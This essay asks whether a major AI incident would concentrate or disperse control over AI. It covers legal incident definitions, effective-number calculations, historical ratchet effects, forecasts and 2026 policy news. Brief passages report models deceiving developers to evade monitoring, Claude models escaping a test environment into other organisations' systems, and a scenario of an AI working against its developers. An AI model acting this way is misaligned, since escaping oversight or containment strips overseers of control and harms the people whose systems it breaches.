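# Scenarios in which a major AI incident disperses control over AI

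## What control over AI means and who holds it

A serious AI accident or attack could leave control over the technology in fewer hands or in more. Many forecasts assume fewer, with a frightened government taking charge of the leading AI companies, or licensing a few trusted firms and shutting out the rest. But the same fear could also disperse control. Voters may blame the government or the big companies, a divided legislature may fail to act while states and cities write their own rules, and other countries may decide to stop relying on foreign systems. The incident could also fill the news for some weeks and leave control roughly where it was.

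Control over AI is the power to decide who may build, hold, use and regulate the most capable AI systems. Concentration is a decrease in the number of public or private actors who hold this power, and dispersal is an increase. These actors can be companies, users, cities, states or countries. Both terms are neutral. A government that alone decides how people may use AI can abuse its position, but if thousands of actors hold control independently, nobody can stop the most reckless of them.

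### What counts as a major AI incident

A major AI incident is an accident, attack or disclosure involving AI that is serious enough to dominate national politics for a time. This definition depends on political effect, unlike those in law. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared legal definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and found that recent regulation tends to define narrow categories of harm and leave the general word "incident" undefined. In the European Union's AI Act, "serious incident" covers death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. In California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most capable models, "critical safety incident" includes some events that have not yet harmed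 anyone, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition, though an earlier version set a much higher bar of 100 people dead or seriously injured, or a billion dollars in damage.

These legal categories include incidents that are unlikely to affect who ends up with control of AI, and they exclude some that could. A single death in a hospital where an AI system malfunctioned is a serious incident under EU law, and the company has ten days to report it, but parliaments will rarely spend time on it. A leaked document showing that a government had been using AI to read its citizens' messages could force a minister out of office, yet fall far outside California's definition. The threshold that New York dropped fits this question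 better, though public attention isn't proportional to casualties or costs.

Some real cases are hard to classify. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had four times escaped a test environment onto the internet and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). These could be counted as one incident or half a dozen, and Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures among the field's unsolved problems. Under a political definition, it makes sense to count a string of disclosures as one incident if voters and legislators treat it as one story.

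The definition is based only on how much attention an event receives. An incident can dominate national politics for a month and leave every company, agency and law in place, so the definition is consistent with the view that incidents change little.

### Four kinds of control

A trained AI model consists largely of weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how the model responds to what a user types. Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting the weights step by step to improve its output. Training takes a great deal of compute, meaning the chips and data centers needed to train and run AI models. Running a finished model also takes compute, though far less for each user. Weights and compute differ in how easily they can be controlled. Anyone who has the file containing the weights can copy it at almost no cost. A data center needs land,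 electricity and scarce chips, it takes a long time to build, and inspectors can find it.

The power to build frontier models, the most capable of their day, lies with whoever can bring together compute, data and skilled researchers. The companies that do this are called frontier labs. As of December 2026, a few US firms lead, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reproduces a ranking of models by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. On September 1, the top four models were closed, meaning their developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, and the next four were open.

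An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machines. Holding weights is a different power from building models, because publishing weights gives others that power permanently. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that people can copy and redistribute published weights indefinitely and that the developer cannot recall them. Users can also remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on data they choose. License terms are a weak restraint. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the license forbade it.

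Still, someone who holds the weights of a model cannot necessarily make the next one. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Someone who holds such a model can run and alter it but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Control over existing models is therefore spread among everyone who has downloaded them, while the supply of new ones depends on a small number of developers, the strongest of which are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that in early December China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. If those developers stopped publishing, people would keep the models they already had, but those models would become outdated.

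Rule-making is a third kind of control, and the US federal government has so far made little use of it, relying instead on promises from companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The accord, as Mascellino describes it, calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees all of this. It creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, so to some extent they make the rules too.

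Federal testing of new models is voluntary, under a framework that the White House completed in August but had not published when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. The federal center that assesses models has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). States have passed AI laws of their own, and the main federal attempts to override these have been an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes. The federal government could make binding rules but mostly does not, and a major incident might prompt it to use that power.

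The last kind of control belongs to countries. Sovereign AI is AI that a country can run and govern without another country's permission. If a health ministry rents a US company's model over the internet, the company can cut off access, and the US government may be able to make it do so. If the ministry has instead downloaded an open-weight model onto its own servers, it can keep using the model whatever anyone abroad decides, at least until it needs new chips or a better model. A country can also train its own model. A public consortium in Switzerland has done this on public supercomputers and, according to Mozilla, released the weights, data and training code, which is more than most open releases offer. In the far north of New Zealand, a broadcaster builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language, under a license that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them.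 Mozilla campaigns for open technology and picked its examples accordingly, and neither project competes with the frontier labs. But they suggest that sovereignty comes in degrees, since a country may be able to transcribe its own language without anyone's permission and still depend entirely on foreigners for the best model available.

These powers can move separately. The table gives examples of what a shift in either direction would look like for each.

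| Kind of control | Fewer hands | More hands |
|---|---|---|
| Building frontier models | A licensing rule that only the largest labs can afford to meet | New labs obtain enough compute to compete |
| Holding weights | Developers stop publishing, and old models fall out of use | A leading lab publishes its weights, or a thief leaks them |
| Making the rules | One national agency replaces state regulators | States and cities write rules that differ |
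| Running AI without foreign permission | Several countries come to rely on a single foreign supplier | More countries run models on chips they own |

### Counting the holders

"Fewer hands" and "more hands" are loose phrases, and counting hands can mislead. If two firms share a market equally and a hundred hobbyists then enter and together take 5 percent of it, the number of holders rises from 2 to 102, but the two firms still hold 95 percent of the market.

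Political scientists met the same difficulty in counting parties, since a parliament with two large parties and six tiny ones does not work like a parliament with eight equal ones. Their usual remedy is the effective number. Write each holder's share as a fraction of the whole, square the shares, add up the squares, and divide 1 by the total:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Squaring shrinks small shares much more than large ones, so small holders add little to N. Including the hundred hobbyists raises N from 2.0 to only about 2.2. N equals the number of holders when all shares are equal and is lower otherwise. For comparison, the effective number of parties is 2.0 in the US House of Representatives elected in 2024 and about 5.1 in the German parliament elected in 2025.

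In an invented case, five firms build frontier models, with shares of 50, 30, 10, 5 and 5 percent. The squares of these shares (0.25, 0.09, 0.01, 0.0025 and 0.0025) add up to 0.355, so N is about 2.8. After a major AI incident, insurance costs rise sharply, investors become fearful, and the three smallest firms drop out, leaving two with 60 and 40 percent. The squares now add up to 0.52, and N falls to about 1.9.

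Suppose that in the same year the federal body that made all the rules loses its authority, and ten states of equal weight take over. Each state then has a tenth of the control over rules, the squared shares add up to 0.1, and N for rule-making rises from 1 to 10. The incident has concentrated model-building and dispersed rule-making. There is no sensible way to average the 1.9 for model-building and the 10 for rule-making to decide whether "control" has spread. Someone who fears a corporate duopoly will look at the first number, while a company lawyer with ten statutes to comply with will look at the second. Much of the disagreement about what an incident would do may come from people having different kinds of control in mind.

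N is only as reliable as the shares used to calculate it, and someone has to choose what those shares measure. For building models, a firm's share of all the compute used in frontier training is a reasonable choice. Control over open weights is harder to measure because nobody keeps a register of who has a copy. Rule-making is harder still, partly because states do not carry equal weight. If companies find it easiest to follow one large state's law everywhere, that state might deserve 40 percent of the total. If the other nine of ten states share the rest equally, N is 5 rather than 10. Counting statutes also overstates dispersal when states copy each other. New York took its definition of a critical safety incident from California, so on that point the two legislatures are closer to one rule-maker than two.

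### Dispersal, slowdown and borders

Dispersal of control and a slowdown of AI are separate effects, though backlash after an incident could produce both. If each of the five invented firms cut its training runs by half, the world would have half as much frontier training, but every firm's share would stay the same and the effective number, N, would still be 2.8. A slowdown can even come with more concentrated control, as when a national government bans large training runs and keeps for itself the power to grant exceptions. Dispersal may speed AI up if a dozen new developers start from weights that a leading lab has published.

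Control over AI can spread among countries while becoming more concentrated within each of them. In another invented case, four equal firms, all in one country, supply the whole world, so N is 4 counted by firm and 1 counted by country. After an incident, four countries each set up a single national operator, and each operator ends up with a quarter of the world's supply. N is still 4 by firm, but it has risen to 4 by country. Yet a citizen of any of these countries who used to choose among four suppliers now has only one, and the government probably has a good deal of influence over it.

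The EU's AI Act similarly both disperses and concentrates control. Worldwide, it adds one more rule-maker for a company in California to deal with, but within the EU it moves to Brussels decisions that each of the 27 member governments might otherwise have made alone. A claim about dispersal therefore has to name both the kind of control and the territory. "Power over AI spread after the incident" could describe a country whose states have taken the lead from a deadlocked national government, or a world of national AI monopolies, and these would be very different to live under.

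## The case that an incident concentrates control

People who expect an incident to concentrate control base their case on how governments behave when frightened. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that politicians would respond more strongly to an AI disaster than they have to the need to prepare for the next pandemic, because the public could blame a company for the disaster, whereas a virus is a natural phenomenon. It predicts a reaction "a lot more like the national security establishment response to 9/11", with new agencies, bigger intelligence budgets and many counterproductive measures.

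The argument has two parts. First, an incident creates demand for somebody to take charge, and the national government is usually best placed to do so. Second, the government keeps some of its new powers after the danger has passed. The argument depends mostly on the second part, because a power that lapses after six months leaves control roughly where it was.

### The ratchet effect

The economic historian Robert Higgs made the best-known case for the second part in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a book about why the US federal government grew so much in the twentieth century. The ratchet effect is the tendency of powers a government takes in a crisis to shrink only partway back afterwards. Higgs divides each episode into five stages (quoted from the book in Lanke (2014), *Crisis and Leviathan by Robert Higgs*): normality before the crisis, expansion, maturity, retrenchment, and normality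 after the crisis. He plots the logarithm of the size of government against time, so steady percentage growth is a straight line and a crisis is a hump. The ratchet is how far the line after the hump lies above where the old line would have been.

Suppose an index of government size stands at 100 and grows by 2 percent a year, so that it would be about 113 after six years. If a crisis instead drives it to 200 and it falls back to 140 by the end of those six years, the government has given up more than half of its gains but is still about a quarter larger than it would have been.

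The First World War is one of Higgs's cases. As late as 1916, the United States had a mostly market economy, according to a summary of his book by its publisher, the Independent Institute. The government's powers began to expand before the country entered the war. The National Defense Act of 1916 let the president place compulsory orders with factories and seize the plants of owners who refused the price that the Secretary of War considered reasonable. That August, Congress passed an army spending act of some fifty pages, with a clause that let the president take over transportation systems in wartime. Sixteen months later, the government used that clause to take over the railroads.

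*How War Amplified Federal Power in the Twentieth Century* (Higgs, 2013) reports that in 1918, when mobilization for the First World War was fully developed, the U.S. government had more than 5,000 mobilization agencies and four million people in the armed forces, from a prewar labor force of 40 million. The government cut back after the armistice and returned the railroads to their owners in 1920. What remained included precedents that officials later used. During the Depression, they modeled the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, which lent federal money to businesses, on a wartime lender, and in 1942 President Roosevelt patterned a new War Labor Board on its First World War predecessor.

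The railroad clause may be the most useful detail for thinking about AI, because officials in an emergency turn to powers that are already in law. A routine clause that legislators pass when there is no crisis could matter more than anything they debate after an incident.

In Higgs's account, a crisis sets off the ratchet only if the public, or at least an elite, is ready to accept a larger state. Unemployment reached 18 percent in the depression of 1893 to 1896, but President Grover Cleveland refused federal relief for the unemployed and opposed an income tax. His position matched the prevailing ideology, and the government did not grow.

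The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that crises explain much of the growth of government. In a passage that Econlib quotes, he points to Sweden, which stayed out of both World Wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, but has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. If governments were going to grow anyway, Higgs attributes growth to crises that didn't cause it. It would be easy to make the same mistake about an AI incident, since federal involvement in AI was already growing before any major incident.

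Higgs measured the growth of government, which does not always concentrate control. If a new federal agency starts testing models that nobody outside the labs tested before, it adds to the number of institutions with some control over AI. It concentrates control only if it takes decisions away from others, such as companies or states.

Higgs's account of the Second World War comes closer to showing concentration among firms. The armed forces had more than 18,000 prime contractors, but a hundred of them got two-thirds of the business. Higgs attributes this to practical reasons rather than a conspiracy. The military wanted goods fast and cared little about price, big firms had the plants and the expertise, and a few suppliers are easier to deal with than many. At the military's insistence, the government also suspended antitrust prosecutions until the war ended.

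### Forecasts for AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the most influential forecast of a government takeover of AI development in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. "No startup can handle superintelligence," Aschenbrenner wrote, and predicted some form of government-led project by 2027 or 2028, with the core researchers working in a secure facility. The project need not involve formal nationalization, since the labs might work with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. Aschenbrenner expected the change to be as fast as in early 2020, when Washington went from ignoring COVID-19 to spending trillions of dollars on it within weeks. The predicted dates have not yet arrived, and the leading labs are still private companies.

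In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, a whistleblower leaks a memo with evidence that the leading company's AI is working against its developers' intentions. The leak causes an outcry, and government officials join the company's leaders on a committee that oversees the project. In one of the two endings, the president then uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in the name of national defense, to move most of the rivals' compute to the leading company, raising its share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent. The effective number of holders stays below 4 when one firm has 50 percent, no matter how many small firms share the rest.

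In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the contributors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This forecast about capability does not settle who will be in charge, but a shorter timeline would leave legislatures less time to prepare, which favors whoever can act without them.

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2024, agreed with Aschenbrenner that the US government would take more control of AI, but they thought a single government project unlikely. Frontier AI had more than a trillion dollars of private funding and was deeply integrated into some of the world's largest companies. A takeover would also remove the competition that policymakers credit for the US lead. They instead expected "soft nationalization", in which the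 government gains control without ownership by using more policy levers as its security concerns grow. The table shows five of the thirteen sets of levers on their preliminary list, each ranging from mild to severe.

| Lever | Mild form | Severe form |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Officials monitor key data from the labs | Officials work permanently inside the labs |
| Management | Officials advise lab leaders | The government appoints or approves executives |
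| Joint work | One-off government contracts | Key teams merge into a federal agency |
| Development | Labs report large training runs | The government bans runs above a set size |
| Customers | Labs disclose who their major customers are | A government agency becomes the sole distributor |

This forecast has held up better so far than the idea of a single project. The Cairo Review's mid-2026 analysis *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* concludes that soft nationalization "is already underway" in the United States and that outright takeover "remains a crisis option". It describes stages in which the government first wants to see what the labs are doing, then wants a say over releases, then builds the labs into defense and intelligence work. It lists four triggers that could speed this up: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a training run that regulators learn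 about too late, military dependence on the models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. None of these requires an accident. If the government moves through the stages anyway, people may credit a later incident with a change that would have happened without it, as in Cowen's point about Sweden.

### Four mechanisms and what they assume

The need for speed favors the executive branch, because legislatures and courts usually take weeks or months to act. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) notes that the Federal Aviation Administration closed US airspace within an hour of the first plane's impact on September 11, 2001. The export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026 was also an executive act. This argument applies only when the emergency calls for a decision that the national executive alone can make, which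 is sometimes not the case. In another of Ortega's examples, the governor of Pennsylvania announced the partial evacuation around the Three Mile Island reactor, some 56 hours after the meltdown. In an AI incident, the developer of a closed model can switch off its own servers before the government responds, while neither the developer nor the president can recall copies of an open-weight model.

Secrecy can also concentrate control. If the evidence about a dangerous model is classified, members of Congress, state regulators and rival firms cannot judge whether the government's response is right, and they may leave the decision to those who can see the evidence. Expertise is another reason to defer. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the National Security Agency (NSA) as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models for weaknesses.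 Secrecy concentrates control only if outsiders trust the people who know more and the evidence stays secret. Legislators who distrust the agency could respond to the secrecy by cutting its powers.

A third argument is that governments can control AI by controlling the hardware. One commenter on the LessWrong post says regulation would struggle if anyone could build a dangerous AI at home on a ten-year-old laptop, just as bans on strong encryption have not stopped teenagers from using encrypted messaging apps. But if building one takes specialized chips that only very large companies can afford, the commenter thinks regulation could work surprisingly well. Frontier training in 2026 looks like the second case, and a government that controls the few large data centers can decide who builds the next model. However, the argument holds only if the danger lies in building models. Running one takes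 far less compute, so if an attacker has caused the incident with an open-weight model, inspecting data centers comes too late. Another commenter doubts that a government could ban clusters of AI chips without also restricting a great deal of other computing, or stop developers from disguising AI work as something else.

Finally, large firms may find new rules easier to bear. Suppose audits and security staff cost any lab $50 million a year. That is half a percent of revenue for a firm with $10 billion in sales, but half of all revenue for a firm with $100 million. This advantage depends on costs being largely fixed and on small firms having to pay them. Lawmakers can exempt small firms by setting a size threshold, which would leave the burden on the large ones.

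On a single day in early December 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a new model to develop the next one. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that the White House adviser David Sacks called the labs' proposals regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

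Sacks may be right that audits would squeeze out small US firms, but the pause in the same package could disperse control by helping the strongest foreign firms. If the pause delayed US labs by its full length and did not apply to Chinese developers, it could use up most of the labs' three-month lead over the best Chinese open-weight model.

### Signs from 2026

The closest thing to a live example of an incident concentrating control involves cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online banking and private messages secure. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the government since the summer that their AI was making unexpectedly fast progress on problems relevant to breaking encryption. The Trump administration then asked the labs to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. Faisal (2026), in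 *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a *New York Times* account that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt the research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency.

*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on December 8 the NSA disputed these reports and said it was not slowing AI, so the central fact is in dispute. Even on VandeHei's account it was a request, and it is unclear whether every lab complied. A request gives an agency influence only as long as the companies go along with it. The government also depended on the labs, since it learned of the progress from them.

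VandeHei goes further, claiming in passing that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA's reviews resemble a secret regulatory regime. If so, federal officials already have something close to a veto over releases, even though testing is officially voluntary and no statute gives them that power. This would be the best evidence so far for the secrecy mechanism, but it comes from one reporter, who doesn't name any of the models.

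Proposals for public ownership are easier to check. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would impose a one-off tax of half their stock on AI companies with yearly sales above $200 million. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* says a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could "block decisions that hurt the American people". Sanders presents this as taking control from a handful of billionaires and giving it to the public.

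The bill would probably concentrate control over decisions, even though it would disperse money, with a first annual payment of about $1,000 per person. Five independent labs of equal size have an effective number of 5. If one commission holds half the votes in each lab, it has 50 percent of the total and the five groups of private owners have 10 percent each. The squared shares then add up to 0.30, and the effective number falls to about 3.3. This understates the change if half the votes are enough to block any decision, since the commission could then stop all five labs.

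Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, but noted that President Trump also liked the idea of a public stake. In September, Sanders and other lawmakers went further and proposed a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). By October, the journalist Ackerman (2026) was calling for nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

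Proposals for emergency powers bear more directly on what happens after an incident, and Ortega's is among the most detailed. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the company would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency would coordinate emergency containment where necessary and investigate the cause. It could then require all relevant AI providers, including those not involved in the incident, to change their security procedures. Ortega wants the burden to stay light while models are harmless and writes that the regime "ratchets upwards" if they become dangerous. Ortega leaves open whether and how the regime would apply to open-weight models.

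Anthropic circulated a much narrower draft bill in October, under which a judge could halt a model only if it posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than a billion dollars in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Leaving the decision to a court gives up some of the speed that makes the executive so powerful in a crisis.

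In one week in November, California and members of Congress proposed laws that would allow emergency shutdowns. None had passed when Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* appeared later that month. A federal shutdown law that overrode the states would be a modern counterpart to the railroad clause of 1916, whereas a California law, with no action from Congress, would add one more official who could order a shutdown.

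Proposals for government control of AI are weak evidence that control is about to move. Adam Thierer, who opposes such control, writes in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for far-reaching political control. If so, we would expect such calls in 2026 even if control were not about to move.

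### What would count against this view

Nobody can test the ratchet in the first weeks after an incident, because an order that takes a model offline for a month is compatible with every view of what incidents do. A useful test would compare how concentrated control is a year or two later, after any emergency measures have been scaled back, with the trend before the incident.

The view that an incident concentrates control over rule-making would be in doubt if federal emergency powers had lapsed by then, or courts had struck them down, while states went on enforcing their own laws. For building models, the argument from compliance costs would look wrong if the largest labs' share of frontier compute fell after new safety rules took effect. The hardware argument would fail, at least for the use of AI, if developers kept publishing open-weight models that were only months behind the frontier.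 And if the exposure of a secret review program led Congress to restrict the agency that ran it, secrecy would have weakened the executive branch.

A federal clampdown that succeeds at home but drives customers abroad would be the hardest result to classify. The Cairo Review warns that every increase in Washington's leverage over model releases makes open-source alternatives, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive. Control would then be more concentrated within the United States but would cover a smaller share of the world's AI.

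## The case that an incident disperses control

A government or a few companies can take control after a major AI incident only if enough people trust them with it. The case for dispersal is that the incident may discredit the labs or the government, send customers to other suppliers, or leave Congress deadlocked.

These four mechanisms can work separately, and each depends on at least one premise that could turn out to be false.

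### Distrust of the labs

Suppose an incident shows that a leading lab's safety assurances were wrong. The public stops believing the other big labs too, because they gave similar assurances. Legislators reject any plan that relies on a few approved firms, since it would reward the companies that failed. Users also move to smaller developers or open-weight models, and the largest labs lose market share.

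Some of this hostility already exists on both left and right. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the big labs' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposes another way to organize safety talks. *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (Bolt, 2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, argues that regulation could cement the big firms' dominance. A bill that gave a handful of labs a protected position would meet opposition from both sides.

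The case for dispersal relies on the doubtful premise that people who abandon one big lab will abandon all of them. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply AI for classified military networks, hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic for refusing the same deal. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app jumped 295 percent in a day, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt*. But many of those users moved to Anthropic, and its app had taken first place in the App Store by March 2, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*. If two labs with 60 and 40 percent of users swap shares, the effective number of holders stays at 1.9. The boycott was over a contract, so it is only a rough guide to what users would do after an accident.

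Lawmakers who distrust the labs may also turn to the federal government. Top Democrats responded to a November Axios report on safety alarms inside the leading AI companies by demanding new restrictions, according to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026). Such restrictions could concentrate control in the national government.

### Distrust of the government

In another scenario, the incident involves a system that the government ran, approved or knew to be dangerous. When this becomes public, giving the government more power looks like rewarding the culprit. Legislators and judges limit the agency responsible, while companies and users adopt tools that officials cannot control. People who expect this often cite Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance.

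Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gives a general version of the argument in *d/acc* (2025). Buterin objects to centralized safety measures because "the center is often itself the source of risk", and uses Covid as the example. Governments had funded research on making viruses more dangerous, which may have started the pandemic. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and coercive distancing rules and vaccine mandates caused a political backlash. The first of these examples is weaker than the other two because the origin of the pandemic is still disputed. Buterin also thinks militaries are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and notes that governments usually exempt their militaries from safety rules.

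The more a government involves itself in AI, the more trouble it will have avoiding blame for an incident. The free-market R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration's proposed stake in OpenAI* objects to a plan for the government to take 5 percent of the company. R Street's Adam Thierer points out that the administration has already used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the closure of an unprofitable plant in Illinois. If officials had that much influence over a lab, they could hardly blame an accident on the lab alone. Soft nationalization could therefore concentrate control at first but make an incident more likely to disperse it.

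However, anger at officials may not reduce the powers of their office. Voters who blame a president can elect another, who inherits the same powers. Officials who approved a dangerous model may also hold the evidence of their approval, and if that evidence is classified, the company that built the model may take all the blame.

### Customers who want models of their own

An incident, or the government's response to it, can interrupt access to a closed model. Customers then look for models they can run themselves. Their demand attracts money to open-weight and national projects, and more people and countries end up holding capable models.

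In June 2026, Anthropic restricted developers from using its new model to build competing technology, and a federal export order then led the company to disable the model worldwide. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argued in *Open platforms beat power plays* (2026) that both events were speeding up efforts by businesses and countries to secure AI "that no one else can terminate". He compared this with Chinese chipmaking, which progressed slowly for decades until the United States restricted China's access to chips.

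The policy writer Dean Ball had made a similar prediction in March, after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, he said foreign governments already feared that an American president would get angry with a country and turn off the public services that relied on US models. He expected the Pentagon's action to increase that fear and worry some American companies. The retired general James "Spider" Marks argued in Fortune (2026) that no commander would accept a weapon or communications network with a single point of failure, and that the military was right to buy AI from several suppliers, including open-weight ones.

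But demand for open models may not produce a supply of them. Ball's host, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute AI2, pointed out that companies sometimes give away one product to help sell another, but nobody has done this with something that costs a trillion dollars to make. Ball was fairly pessimistic about open models for the next five years and optimistic only in the long run. The three-month gap between the best open-weight and closed models in early December suggests that supply has held up so far.

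The government could also restrict open models. In *6 months to live for open models*, Lambert (2026) warned in July that these models had no rich company to defend them in Washington.

Even if customers leave the US labs, they may end up relying on a few developers elsewhere. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of a year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. People had built more than 200,000 variants of one Chinese family, Alibaba's Qwen. Such sharing disperses weights widely without dispersing the power to build models.

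### A deadlocked legislature

After an incident, nearly every member of Congress may want to act on AI. But some want licensing, others want to protect open models or override state laws, and none of these groups has enough votes to pass a bill. State legislatures, where one party often controls both chambers, pass their own laws. Cities use their powers over land and purchasing, and injured people sue. AI companies then answer to dozens of rule-makers.

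In September 2026, the labs' leaders were warning loudly about their own technology, but Congress was struggling to agree on a response. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington". The Senate Commerce Committee was holding bipartisan talks, but *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found little agreement among members. A disaster would put more pressure on Congress than a warning does, so this disagreement may not show how members would vote after a disaster.

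The chain also assumes that if Congress does nothing, the president does nothing either. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue nearly the opposite, that decades of accumulated veto points have made ordinary lawmaking so slow that action by the president alone, for instance under the Defense Production Act, looks like the solution. Deadlock would then concentrate control in the executive. But while a president can restrict exports under existing law, an executive order cannot repeal a state's AI statute. A deadlocked Congress could therefore leave the president with more control over the labs and the states with more control over how people use AI.

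### Dispersal by design and by default

Dispersal by design comes from a law or program that deliberately spreads control, such as public funding for open-weight models. Dispersal by default happens when nobody manages to take control, as when a federal bill fails and states keep passing their own laws. A government that spreads control on purpose can also prepare for the risks, for example by paying hospitals to secure their networks. If control spreads by default, nobody may have prepared. Dispersal by default is often easier to reverse, though, because Congress can override fifty state laws with one act but cannot recall published weights.

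The four mechanisms mostly disperse control without anyone planning it, whereas most people who argue for dispersal want it to be deliberate. Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed case for deliberate dispersal in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They contrast two ways of handling dangerous AI. Nonproliferation limits how many actors can obtain powerful models, through licenses, export controls or bans on open weights. Resilience improves society's capacity to deal with harm from any source.

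"AI as Normal Technology" argues that nonproliferation, the policy of keeping models in a few hands, gets harder to enforce as training becomes cheaper and creates single points of failure. If thousands of products use the same model, one flaw exposes all of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through machines that all ran Microsoft Windows. Nonproliferation also leaves society poorly prepared if somebody steals the weights. The paper instead favors several regulators, ideally in competition, and more open releases.

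But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that these two measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and that defending against such an AI would require central control. They doubt that such an AI is coming, so they recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects their view of AI but says their policies may still be right, because defenders must not slow down while attackers speed up.

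Buterin also wants to strengthen defense without giving central authorities more power, with tools such as cheap air testers and open-source vaccines. For AI, the first step would be liability, which lets people sue whoever caused the harm. Buterin would consider extending it to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, so that everyone has a reason to secure their machines. If liability proved too weak, Buterin would fall back on a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval each week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so the three bodies could not favor one country or company. Even so, this proposal from a leading advocate of decentralization would create an extreme concentration of one power.

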